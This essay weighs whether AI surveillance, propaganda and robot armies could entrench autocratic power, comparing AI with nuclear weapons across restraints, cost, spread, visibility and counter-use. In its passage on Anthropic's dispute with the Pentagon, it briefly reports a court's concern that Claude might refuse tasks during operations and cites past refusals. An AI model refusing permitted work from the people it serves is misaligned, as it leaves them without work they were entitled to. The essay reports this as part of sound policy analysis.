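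Unmanned weapons can also need many people, each of whom could refuse to do their job. In 2011 the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including pilots, mechanics and analysts. Better software could replace the pilots and analysts, but replacing the mechanics would take capable robots. Small, cheap drones need much less support, but they still depend on people to make, charge and transport them, and those people could refuse too.

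Military AI in 2026 makes the later dates somewhat less reassuring. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. It also reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the rule that a human must always choose the target. On the other hand, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, promised that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*

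A drone that can hit a tank without its operator is still far less capable than a machine that can search a block of flats and guard prisoners. People have underestimated this gap before. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". But even if a machine army is ten years away, governments will have to decide who will command it before they buy it, so part of the danger may be urgent long before the army exists.

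It is also uncertain whether AI would make a ruler's power permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Surveillance leaves several of these means intact, since officials can still resign, soldiers can still mutiny and rulers still die. Forethought argues that machines would replace the officials and soldiers, and that the ruler could leave behind AI systems that kept pursuing his goals after his death.

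The last step assumes that AI could keep following one person's wishes for generations, even as circumstances changed in ways he never imagined. Nobody knows how to build such a system. A machine army might also change hands very easily. If a president can seize it by hacking, so can his successor, a foreign government or one of his engineers. Hacking would not give them control of human soldiers who served him willingly.

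### Two imagined governments

In a hypothetical case, a president loses an election and refuses to leave office. He has excellent surveillance, controls the main television channels and chatbots, and has 60,000 police who will obey him, but the army will not fire on civilians. His software finds most of the opposition's organisers, and the police arrest 500 of them on the first night. He uses the chatbots to tell people that the vote was fraudulent and that the streets are empty.

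This may be enough, because if the arrests prevent a large protest, nobody asks the army to shoot and its unwillingness doesn't matter. But suppose 300,000 people come to the capital anyway, perhaps because a bystander has filmed the police beating a student to death. Even if the president could bring every police officer in the country to the capital, protesters would outnumber them five to one, and he would be unable to clear the square despite knowing many of the protesters' names.

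Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president, had a similar problem in 2011. He had a large and feared security service, but crowds overwhelmed the police on 28 January, the army did not fire on the protesters, and he resigned two weeks later. Better surveillance might have let him stop the first marches. Current tools therefore only partly satisfy premise 5. They can help a government survive for years by keeping opposition small, but they cannot guarantee its survival once opposition is large and the army refuses to help.

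A president with 50,000 armed robots that obey only him could seize parliament in a morning, even in a country with few cameras and poor records. He could clear the same square without any soldier's consent. The robots could not mutiny, and a larger crowd would only increase the number of casualties.

He would find governing harder. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in about three weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents whom they often could not tell from other Iraqis. The president's robots would have the same difficulty. They could punish a whole neighbourhood for a bomb, but that would give more people a reason to plant bombs. Unless machines also ran the economy, he would need electricians, farmers and doctors, who could strike or work slowly. He could threaten to shoot them, but it is hard to force people to do skilled work well, such as repairing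 a power station.

But he could overcome his lack of information fairly quickly. Every robot would carry cameras and microphones, and he could send some robots to the telephone companies to demand their customers' records. The president with the unwilling army cannot use his cameras to get soldiers in the same way. This favours the view that advanced AI is the larger danger, since a ruler with enough force can get surveillance much more easily than a ruler with surveillance can get force.

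His best chance would be to replace the army gradually. He could use officers' messages to decide whom to promote, buy robots for the border first, and later station some near the capital. The officers would have strong reasons to stop him, and for a time they would have the weapons to do it. But before there were enough robots to defeat them, they would have to recognise what the robots were for and organise against him while he read their messages.

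## What restrains governments from using these tools

Relying on officers to resist a ruler is dangerous, because they would act late and have to organise while he reads their messages. Laws, suppliers and foreign governments might restrain him sooner, as they have helped keep most countries from building nuclear weapons.

### Why nuclear weapons spread slowly

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which a country has to produce in a large plant, or plutonium, which it has to make in a reactor and then separate. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and stray particles can reveal what goes on inside them.

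The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, depends on these physical facts. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their compliance. Its inspectors measure stocks of nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. In 2003 they found traces of undeclared highly enriched uranium in Iran.

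The system has failed several times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But inspectors at least know which materials to look for. The norm against using nuclear weapons is even easier to monitor, because no government could secretly destroy a city with one.

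Constitutions, statutes, the terms on which companies sell AI, and controls on chip sales all restrain governments' use of AI for surveillance and propaganda. These restraints are weaker than those on nuclear weapons. Surveillance and propaganda need no ingredient as rare as plutonium, and no international agency inspects them.

### The Fourth Amendment and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is good reason to expect the search to find evidence of a crime. Mass surveillance could not meet that standard, because the government has no reason to suspect most of the people it watches. But this protection applies only to what courts consider a search.

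In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. It limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the court ruled 5–4 that they had needed one.

The police in *Carpenter* had forced phone companies to hand over the records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency took the view that the ruling did not apply to data it could buy. On that reading, an agency that needs a judge's permission to demand a week of someone's movements from a phone company can buy several years of them from a broker without it. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei's *Policy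 on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to close this loophole before AI makes the data much more revealing.

Amodei also thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places. The Supreme Court's 1967 holding that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public supports his view. But courts may be better able to stop such surveillance than he fears. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used planes to photograph about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but the police could follow the dots from place to place. Judges who objected to this would probably also object to transcripts of everyone's conversations. However, the ruling binds federal courts in only five states. Amodei would prefer new legislation or even a constitutional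 amendment.

Courts also cannot act until somebody brings a case, which is difficult when the surveillance is secret. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one American surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, illegally disclosed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under another law, with a secret court's approval. The public could challenge the programme only after this disclosure. In 2015 an appeals court found it illegal and Congress ended it.

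### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

A statute can forbid particular uses of AI without waiting for a court to decide what counts as a search. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned:

- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions
- databases of faces that companies or governments build by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras
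- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest only on profiling or personality traits
- the use of faces and other biometric data to infer people's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation
- social scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm

These bans would cover much of what police did in Xinjiang and in the Moscow metro. But police in the EU may still use live face recognition to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of serious crimes listed in the law. National law has to allow it, and a judge or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

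Article 5 also leaves police free to run face recognition on recorded footage, under looser conditions. It may matter little to a protester whether police identify him during the march or the next morning. The ban on predicting crime has a similar weakness, because a system that also uses facts about someone's conduct may fall outside it.

The widest gap in the EU's AI Act is in Article 2, which exempts AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments that want to watch their opponents often describe them as a threat to national security. European human rights law still applies to exempted uses.

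National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Hungary showed the difficulty in 2025, when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke Article 5, since joining a march is not a serious crime. At least 100,000 people still marched through Budapest in June. The police announced that they would not pursue the marchers, who seem to have been protected more by the size of the crowd than by the Act.

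There is even less law against propaganda. A chatbot that argues for the government's tax policy would probably not cause the "significant harm" that Article 5 requires for a ban. In the United States, annual spending laws forbid agencies to pay for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. In 2005 Congress's auditors found that the Education Department had broken this rule by secretly paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its schools policy. The auditors had no power to punish anyone. The rule also covers only what an agency spends, so it would not stop a friendly company from adjusting its own chatbot to favour the government.

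### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can refuse to sell to a government or set conditions on the sale. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fought over two such conditions.

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and argued that AI enables forms of domestic surveillance that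 existing law does not address.

The department argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore claimed to want much the same outcome, but a promise to obey the law means little where the law is unclear. If agencies can legally buy location records in bulk, "all lawful uses" would let them analyse those records with Claude, while Anthropic's condition might forbid it.

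On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning his negotiator sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

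Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with conflicting results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no technical means to do this once it had delivered a model, and the government no longer claimed otherwise.

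On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during active operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and on past refusals, even though Anthropic had since fixed the problem. They also concluded that the government had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

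Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) compares them.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes, according to the California court | No, according to the majority in Washington |
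| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The dissenting judge in Washington thought that FASCSA required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but it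 cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

The Washington ruling could make other companies less willing to set conditions. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials asked the court to reconsider the ruling. They argued that no company can keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a risk designation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks commanders can't be sure they can rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

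Thayer has a point about democracy, since Americans elect their president but not the head of Anthropic. But neither court decided whether the government may carry out mass surveillance with AI, and Judge Lin accepted that the department can choose whichever supplier it likes. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal may therefore delay a government, but will stop it only if the other capable suppliers also refuse and free models are not good enough for the job.

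Even a condition that the government accepts is hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it would not know if officials used Claude to monitor Americans. It could find out only by building a way to watch how the department uses Claude, which would give the department a much better reason to call the company a security risk. And a government without independent courts could order the company to comply.

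### Controls on chips

Export controls on chips are the closest equivalent to controls on uranium. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines there.

Amodei considers these controls perhaps the most important single measure against AI-enabled autocracy. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in its ability to make leading chips in quantity, and expects powerful AI to arrive during those years. In his later essay, he proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Countries that wanted to join would have to reject AI-powered repression. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states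 would give up a dangerous use of a technology in return for its benefits.

The main objection is that surveillance needs far fewer chips than the training of a leading model. The earlier example of a government reading everything that 80 million people say, or about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, gives a rough idea:

- A small model that uses 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) per token needs about 20 billion calculations for each one, or 3.4 × 10²² a day.
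- Nvidia's H100, a leading chip from 2022, can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful calculations a day if it runs at 40% of its maximum speed.
- The government would therefore need about 1,000 of them.

China's 1.4 billion people would require about 17,000 chips. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in 2024. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips that year. Those chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but there would be enough. Transcribing speech or using a larger model would take more chips, while matching faces or applying simple rules would take fewer.

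Export controls can therefore do little to stop a large state from reading its citizens' messages. They have a better chance of delaying the advanced AI that could run a drone army, because training and running it would take far more chips. Even that delay depends on governments continuing to enforce the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China. Critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, also argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry.

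Autocracies friendly to the United States face fewer obstacles to buying chips. In November 2025 the US government authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips to a company in Saudi Arabia, and the same number to one in the United Arab Emirates. By the calculation above, either country would need fewer than 500 H100s to read everything its people say. Export controls also don't limit what the United States does with its own chips.

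Governments can aim controls at surveillance instead of computing power. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports of American technology to 28 Chinese organisations because of the repression in Xinjiang. The list included the region's police, the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. The restrictions caused the companies some trouble, but Chinese police could still buy from them.

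### A ban and how to check it

Amodei wants a norm closer to the one against using nuclear weapons. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda with AI "entirely illegitimate", even for democracies, but is less absolute about autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice. He wants democracies to forbid the abuses at home first, then use that example to build an international taboo. He argues that large-scale surveillance or propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

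International courts can already treat persecution and unlawful imprisonment as crimes against humanity if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Amodei's proposal would add most if it made the surveillance itself a crime, so prosecutors could act before mass arrests. It would also require governments to agree on a definition of the crime. Nearly every government collects some data in bulk and campaigns for its own policies, so a definition broad enough to cover a careful tyrant's actions might also cover a census or a vaccination campaign.

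The countries that matter most would be hard to prosecute. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court, and each can veto a referral by the UN Security Council. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the matter.

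A taboo also requires a way to detect violations, and outsiders can see very little when a state uses software secretly on its own territory. A thousand H100 chips would fit in one large room and use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. The same machines could answer customer complaints and search private messages on the same day. Officials could delete the program before an inspector arrived and restore a copy afterward. To prove what the machines had been doing, the government would have to show the inspector its intelligence files, which even an innocent government would refuse to do.

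Governments can secretly break a ban that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It helped to launch the 1972 treaty that outlawed them, then built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. A surveillance system with a few hundred staff would have fewer potential defectors.

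A government can hide its surveillance software more easily than what it does with the results. To make people obey, it has to arrest, threaten or punish them, and they and their families can talk. Outsiders learned about the surveillance platform in Xinjiang partly in this way, without any official inspection. Such evidence arrives late and reveals little about surveillance that has not yet led to punishment, but it can still lead to sanctions or cause a company to stop selling the technology.

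Democracies could check their own agencies much more closely. The law could require every surveillance system to log each search in a record that its operators cannot alter, and let judges or independent inspectors with security clearance examine the records and the code. Such inspectors would see far more than any foreign agency could, but they would depend on the government they were inspecting. The United States already has a small board that reviews how counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to open new investigations.

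## The nuclear comparison, feature by feature

Inspectors can find uranium more easily than surveillance software. Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in five other ways that affect who gains power from them: whom they can threaten, what they cost, how they spread between countries, whether anyone notices their use, and whether the people they threaten can use them too.

### Target

A nuclear missile doesn't depend on anything in the country it hits, so a government can use it to threaten people it has never ruled. But it is almost useless against the people that government does rule, as the colonial revolts and the Soviet collapse showed.

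Surveillance depends on powers that a government has mainly on its own territory, such as ordering phone companies to hand over records, making people carry identity cards and sending officers to a suspect's door. A foreign intelligence service can often collect, link and interpret people's messages, but it can rarely act on what it learns. If the US National Security Agency intercepts a message from Tehran, it has no police there to arrest the sender.

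Propaganda crosses borders more easily, but a government has far more influence where it can also silence its competitors. Orwell wrote in 1945 that people had once expected radio to bring nations together, but that it had become a way of insulating them from one another. China has since done much the same with the internet by blocking foreign websites and censoring chatbots.

Both technologies can help a ruler against opponents at home and abroad. A ruler can use surveillance to silence an exile by threatening relatives who stayed behind, and a nuclear arsenal helps him at home by discouraging foreign armies from aiding his opponents.

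Rulers can also use surveillance more often than nuclear weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and few people would believe a threat to use one over a minor dispute such as fishing rights, which helps explain why nuclear threats win so few concessions. Surveillance works in small matters too. A government can use it every day to fine one person, cancel another's train ticket and arrest a third, without disrupting the economy. Orwell's fear that ordinary people would lose the power to revolt fits surveillance better than it fits the bomb.

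### Cost

Orwell argued that costly weapons favour despots, while cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. He added that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as there is no defence against it. AI fits both parts of this rule, because leading models are extremely expensive to develop but almost free to copy.

Epoch AI (2026), which tracks AI progress, estimates that the cost of training leading models multiplies by 3.5 every year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. The final training run is only a small part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training of models it released.

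Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Part of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but few organisations could afford even a fraction of the total.

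AI differs most from the bomb in how easily it can be copied. Soviet spies obtained the American bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and make plutonium. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a copy works as well as the original. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download these open-weight models and run them privately.

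Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers:

- Since January 2026 they have trailed by four months on average, Epoch AI found in May, using an index that combines many tests. The gap was about the same size as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.
- The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In April CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.
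- On hacking tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October 2026.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while an AI company's lead over freely available models now lasts between four and eight months. One reason the lead is short is that AI companies spend most of their money finding out what works, and a competitor who learns the answer can get similar results for much less. But the lead could grow if companies stopped publishing their models' weights, and even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly.

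Cheap language models mainly help governments that could not previously afford enough people to read what they collected, although by Orwell's rule a cheap weapon should help ordinary people. Surveillance requires access to records and the authority to act on them, and governments already have both. A farmer with a musket had much the same weapon as a soldier, but a citizen who downloads the same language model as the police still cannot tap a cable, demand a neighbour's phone records or arrest anyone.

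The price is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. If the same trend applied to the earlier example of a government reading everything 80 million people say, the annual bill for reading would drop from $60 million to $6–12 million after one year, and to $2.4 million or less after two. The government would still have to pay for microphones, transcription and police.

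Orwell's rule fits the leading models much better. If only a few companies and governments could afford AI that replaced soldiers, that AI would be a tyrannical weapon in his sense, at least until others obtained copies and built machines for the copies to control.

### Spread

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but far more have bought AI surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. They started with a Carnegie Endowment list of 1,300 sources, then used software to search company websites and news reports. Research assistants checked every deal.

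China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, far less than a nuclear weapons program costs, though the value was known for only about 5% of deals. Companies publicized sales to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait in press releases, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had to sell nuclear technology to Libya and North Korea through a secret network.

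Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought surveillance AI an average of 18 times each, and autocracies and weak democracies about 8.5 times. Mature democracies are generally richer, however, so Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. By that measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales had no clear bias of this kind.

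Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points, although the estimates are imprecise. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases kept anyone in power. Of 21 less democratic countries that bought relatively large amounts from China during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy. Of 23 that bought less, five did. If the purchases made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in countries that bought more during unrest, but they think a government's decision to tighten control may lead to both the purchases and the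 worse elections. The data include purchases by businesses as well as governments, and they end before modern language models.

The spread of nuclear weapons and the spread of surveillance affect power differently. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely, because each new nuclear state could deter the others. Many scholars disagree with him, but his argument describes a way that spread can limit power. Pakistan's bomb, for example, restricts what India's government can do. Surveillance has no such effect as it spreads, since cameras in Kenya do not make a Ugandan dissident any safer from cameras in Uganda.

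As more governments buy surveillance technology, it spreads among states but may concentrate power within each of them. The supplier may gain some power too. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. Buyers who fear depending on China can get similar systems from American and German companies, or use open-weight models to do some of the analysis without contacting the models' makers.

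### Visibility

A nuclear strike is impossible to miss, and even a test is hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within a week. A surveillance system can be built without any event that obvious. For example, a city might install cameras to catch thieves, an agency might join two databases to find tax cheats, and a new law might then give the police access to the footage and the combined data.

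Amodei thinks nuclear deterrence might fail against AI. He suggests that a power might take over other countries using only surveillance and propaganda, without creating a "clear moment" at which a nuclear response would seem appropriate. He writes that powerful AI might also weaken the deterrent directly by locating and striking nuclear submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or hacking the satellites that detect launches. He is not sure that any of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it is impossible.

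His argument about the missing moment resembles what Thomas Schelling called salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water first dips his feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single step seems serious enough to punish. Similarly, a government would look absurd if it threatened nuclear war over another country's new camera network, or over the next small step after that.

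But a clear moment of repression would often make no difference, because nuclear deterrence has never protected people from their own rulers. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, possibly thousands, while foreign journalists were in the city. Other governments imposed sanctions, but none threatened a nuclear attack.

The takeover of another country is a better test of Amodei's argument, and something like it happened during the American nuclear monopoly. By February 1948, Czechoslovakia's Communist Party ran the interior ministry and was filling the police with its supporters. Twelve ministers resigned in protest, the party sent police and armed workers onto the streets, and within days President Edvard Beneš accepted a communist-controlled government. The Soviet Union backed the takeover without invading, and the United States did not use or threaten to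 use its bombs.

This supports Amodei's conclusion more than his reason for it. The crisis was public and lasted only a few days, so Western governments had a clear moment to act. But the bomb helped them no more than it had against the Soviet army in Poland. They responded the following year by forming NATO.

The Czechoslovak takeover also depended on thousands of local party members and police officers. A foreign government with AI would still need people inside the target country to open its databases and make arrests, unless it had robots or could persuade the existing officials to obey. The persuasion experiments provide no evidence that current models could persuade a whole government to obey.

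If a foreign power's propaganda helped a friendly candidate win an election in a nuclear-armed country, the new leader would control the missiles meant to keep foreigners out. A nuclear monarchy makes this easier, because the foreign power has to win over only one person or a handful. But an election also gives people a chance to respond. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Critics said the evidence was too weak to justify cancelling a vote, which shows how hard it is to respond to propaganda when nobody can measure its effects.

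The technical threats to deterrence are a less convincing route to safe conquest. Hacking the warning satellites might delay retaliation, but submarines could still fire after the attack. An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time and couldn't fully test its plan without starting the war. A single missed submarine could destroy dozens of cities. A leader might take that risk if he trusted his AI completely, but even a small doubt should deter him.

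Gradual change probably weakens milder responses, such as sanctions and protests, more than it weakens nuclear deterrence. Foreign governments usually impose sanctions after an arrest or a massacre, and crowds often gather after a death or a stolen election. A government that adds one surveillance database at a time gives foreign governments and protesters fewer such events to respond to.

### Counter-use

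Ordinary people can use some of the same computing technology that governments use to watch them, but they cannot keep nuclear weapons to protect themselves from the state.

Encryption is the strongest example. Apps such as Signal scramble a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. A government that copies the message from a cable cannot read it, and a better language model will not help. A common type of key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, so a machine that guessed a billion billion keys every second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

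Even when messages are encrypted, a phone company can record who contacted whom and when, and an informant or an AI persona in a group chat can read the messages. Police who hack a phone can also read its messages once the phone has decrypted them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A poor country's police could afford that, though a victim would still have to click on a link.

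A government can also ban the tools. In 2024 Apple removed WhatsApp from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. People can get around such bans, but having a banned app may make them suspects, as it did in Xinjiang.

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI assistants could shift power from politicians to citizens by making knowledge easier to get. A voter could have an assistant check a minister's claims against the evidence and against what the minister said five years ago. Politicians who expected an immediate check might make fewer dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false.

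Citizens could also use AI to watch the government. In 2016 Brazilian activists built a program called Rosie, which searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious payments and publishes the results. Checking the claims by hand would take an enormous amount of work.

Both examples work best where people are already fairly free. Rosie needs a parliament that publishes its expenses, and activists who can accuse politicians without going to prison. In the experiment, AI improved people's knowledge by about as much as ordinary internet searches did, and autocracies have coexisted with search engines for decades. Page makes his case conditional on assistants that serve their users' interests, and on competition and openness that stop AI companies from slanting the answers. He also describes the opposite outcome, in which a state assigns an AI agent to every citizen to monitor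 their conversations, including those with their AI assistants. The state might then learn who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest.

In response to such hopes, Amodei argues that defenders will need comparably powerful AI to match an attacker's drones, hackers or propaganda. He assumes that ordinary citizens will have no such AI of their own.

Amodei's reply is right about drones, because an AI assistant on a laptop cannot stop an armed drone. Encryption is a counterexample, since an ordinary phone can encrypt a message that no computer could decrypt by guessing. Powerful AI might find flaws in the phone or the encryption, but Amodei concedes that cybersecurity defences have some hope of keeping up with attacks if people invest in them.

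Citizens may also have better AI than he assumes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. The surveillance system in the earlier example needs about one leading chip for every 80,000 people, and those people's phones and laptops together have far more computing power than that chip.

The citizens cannot safely use that power together. The government has everyone's records in one place and police who follow orders, while each citizen has a private assistant and may not know whom to trust. Page's case is therefore stronger in a democracy that still has free courts and a free press, and Amodei's is stronger once a government controls the networks, the assistants and the police.

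| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI surveillance and propaganda | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign countries, with almost no use at home | Mainly a government's own citizens | Each gives power over different people |
| Cost | High for every state that builds them | High for leading models, low for copies that trail by months | Orwell's rule fits leading models, but cheap copies help rulers more than citizens |
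| Spread | Nine states, which can deter one another | Buyers in 136 countries by 2021, with no deterrent effect on one another | AI reaches more governments and may concentrate power inside each |
| Visibility | A strike is unmistakable | Control can grow in small steps | AI gives outsiders and citizens fewer occasions to respond |
| Counter-use | Citizens cannot own the weapon or defend themselves with it | Citizens can use encryption and AI assistants unless the government stops them | AI leaves citizens some defence where these tools are available |

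The analogy depends most on whether citizens can counter AI surveillance and propaganda. If they can, they are not as helpless as a city facing a nuclear missile.
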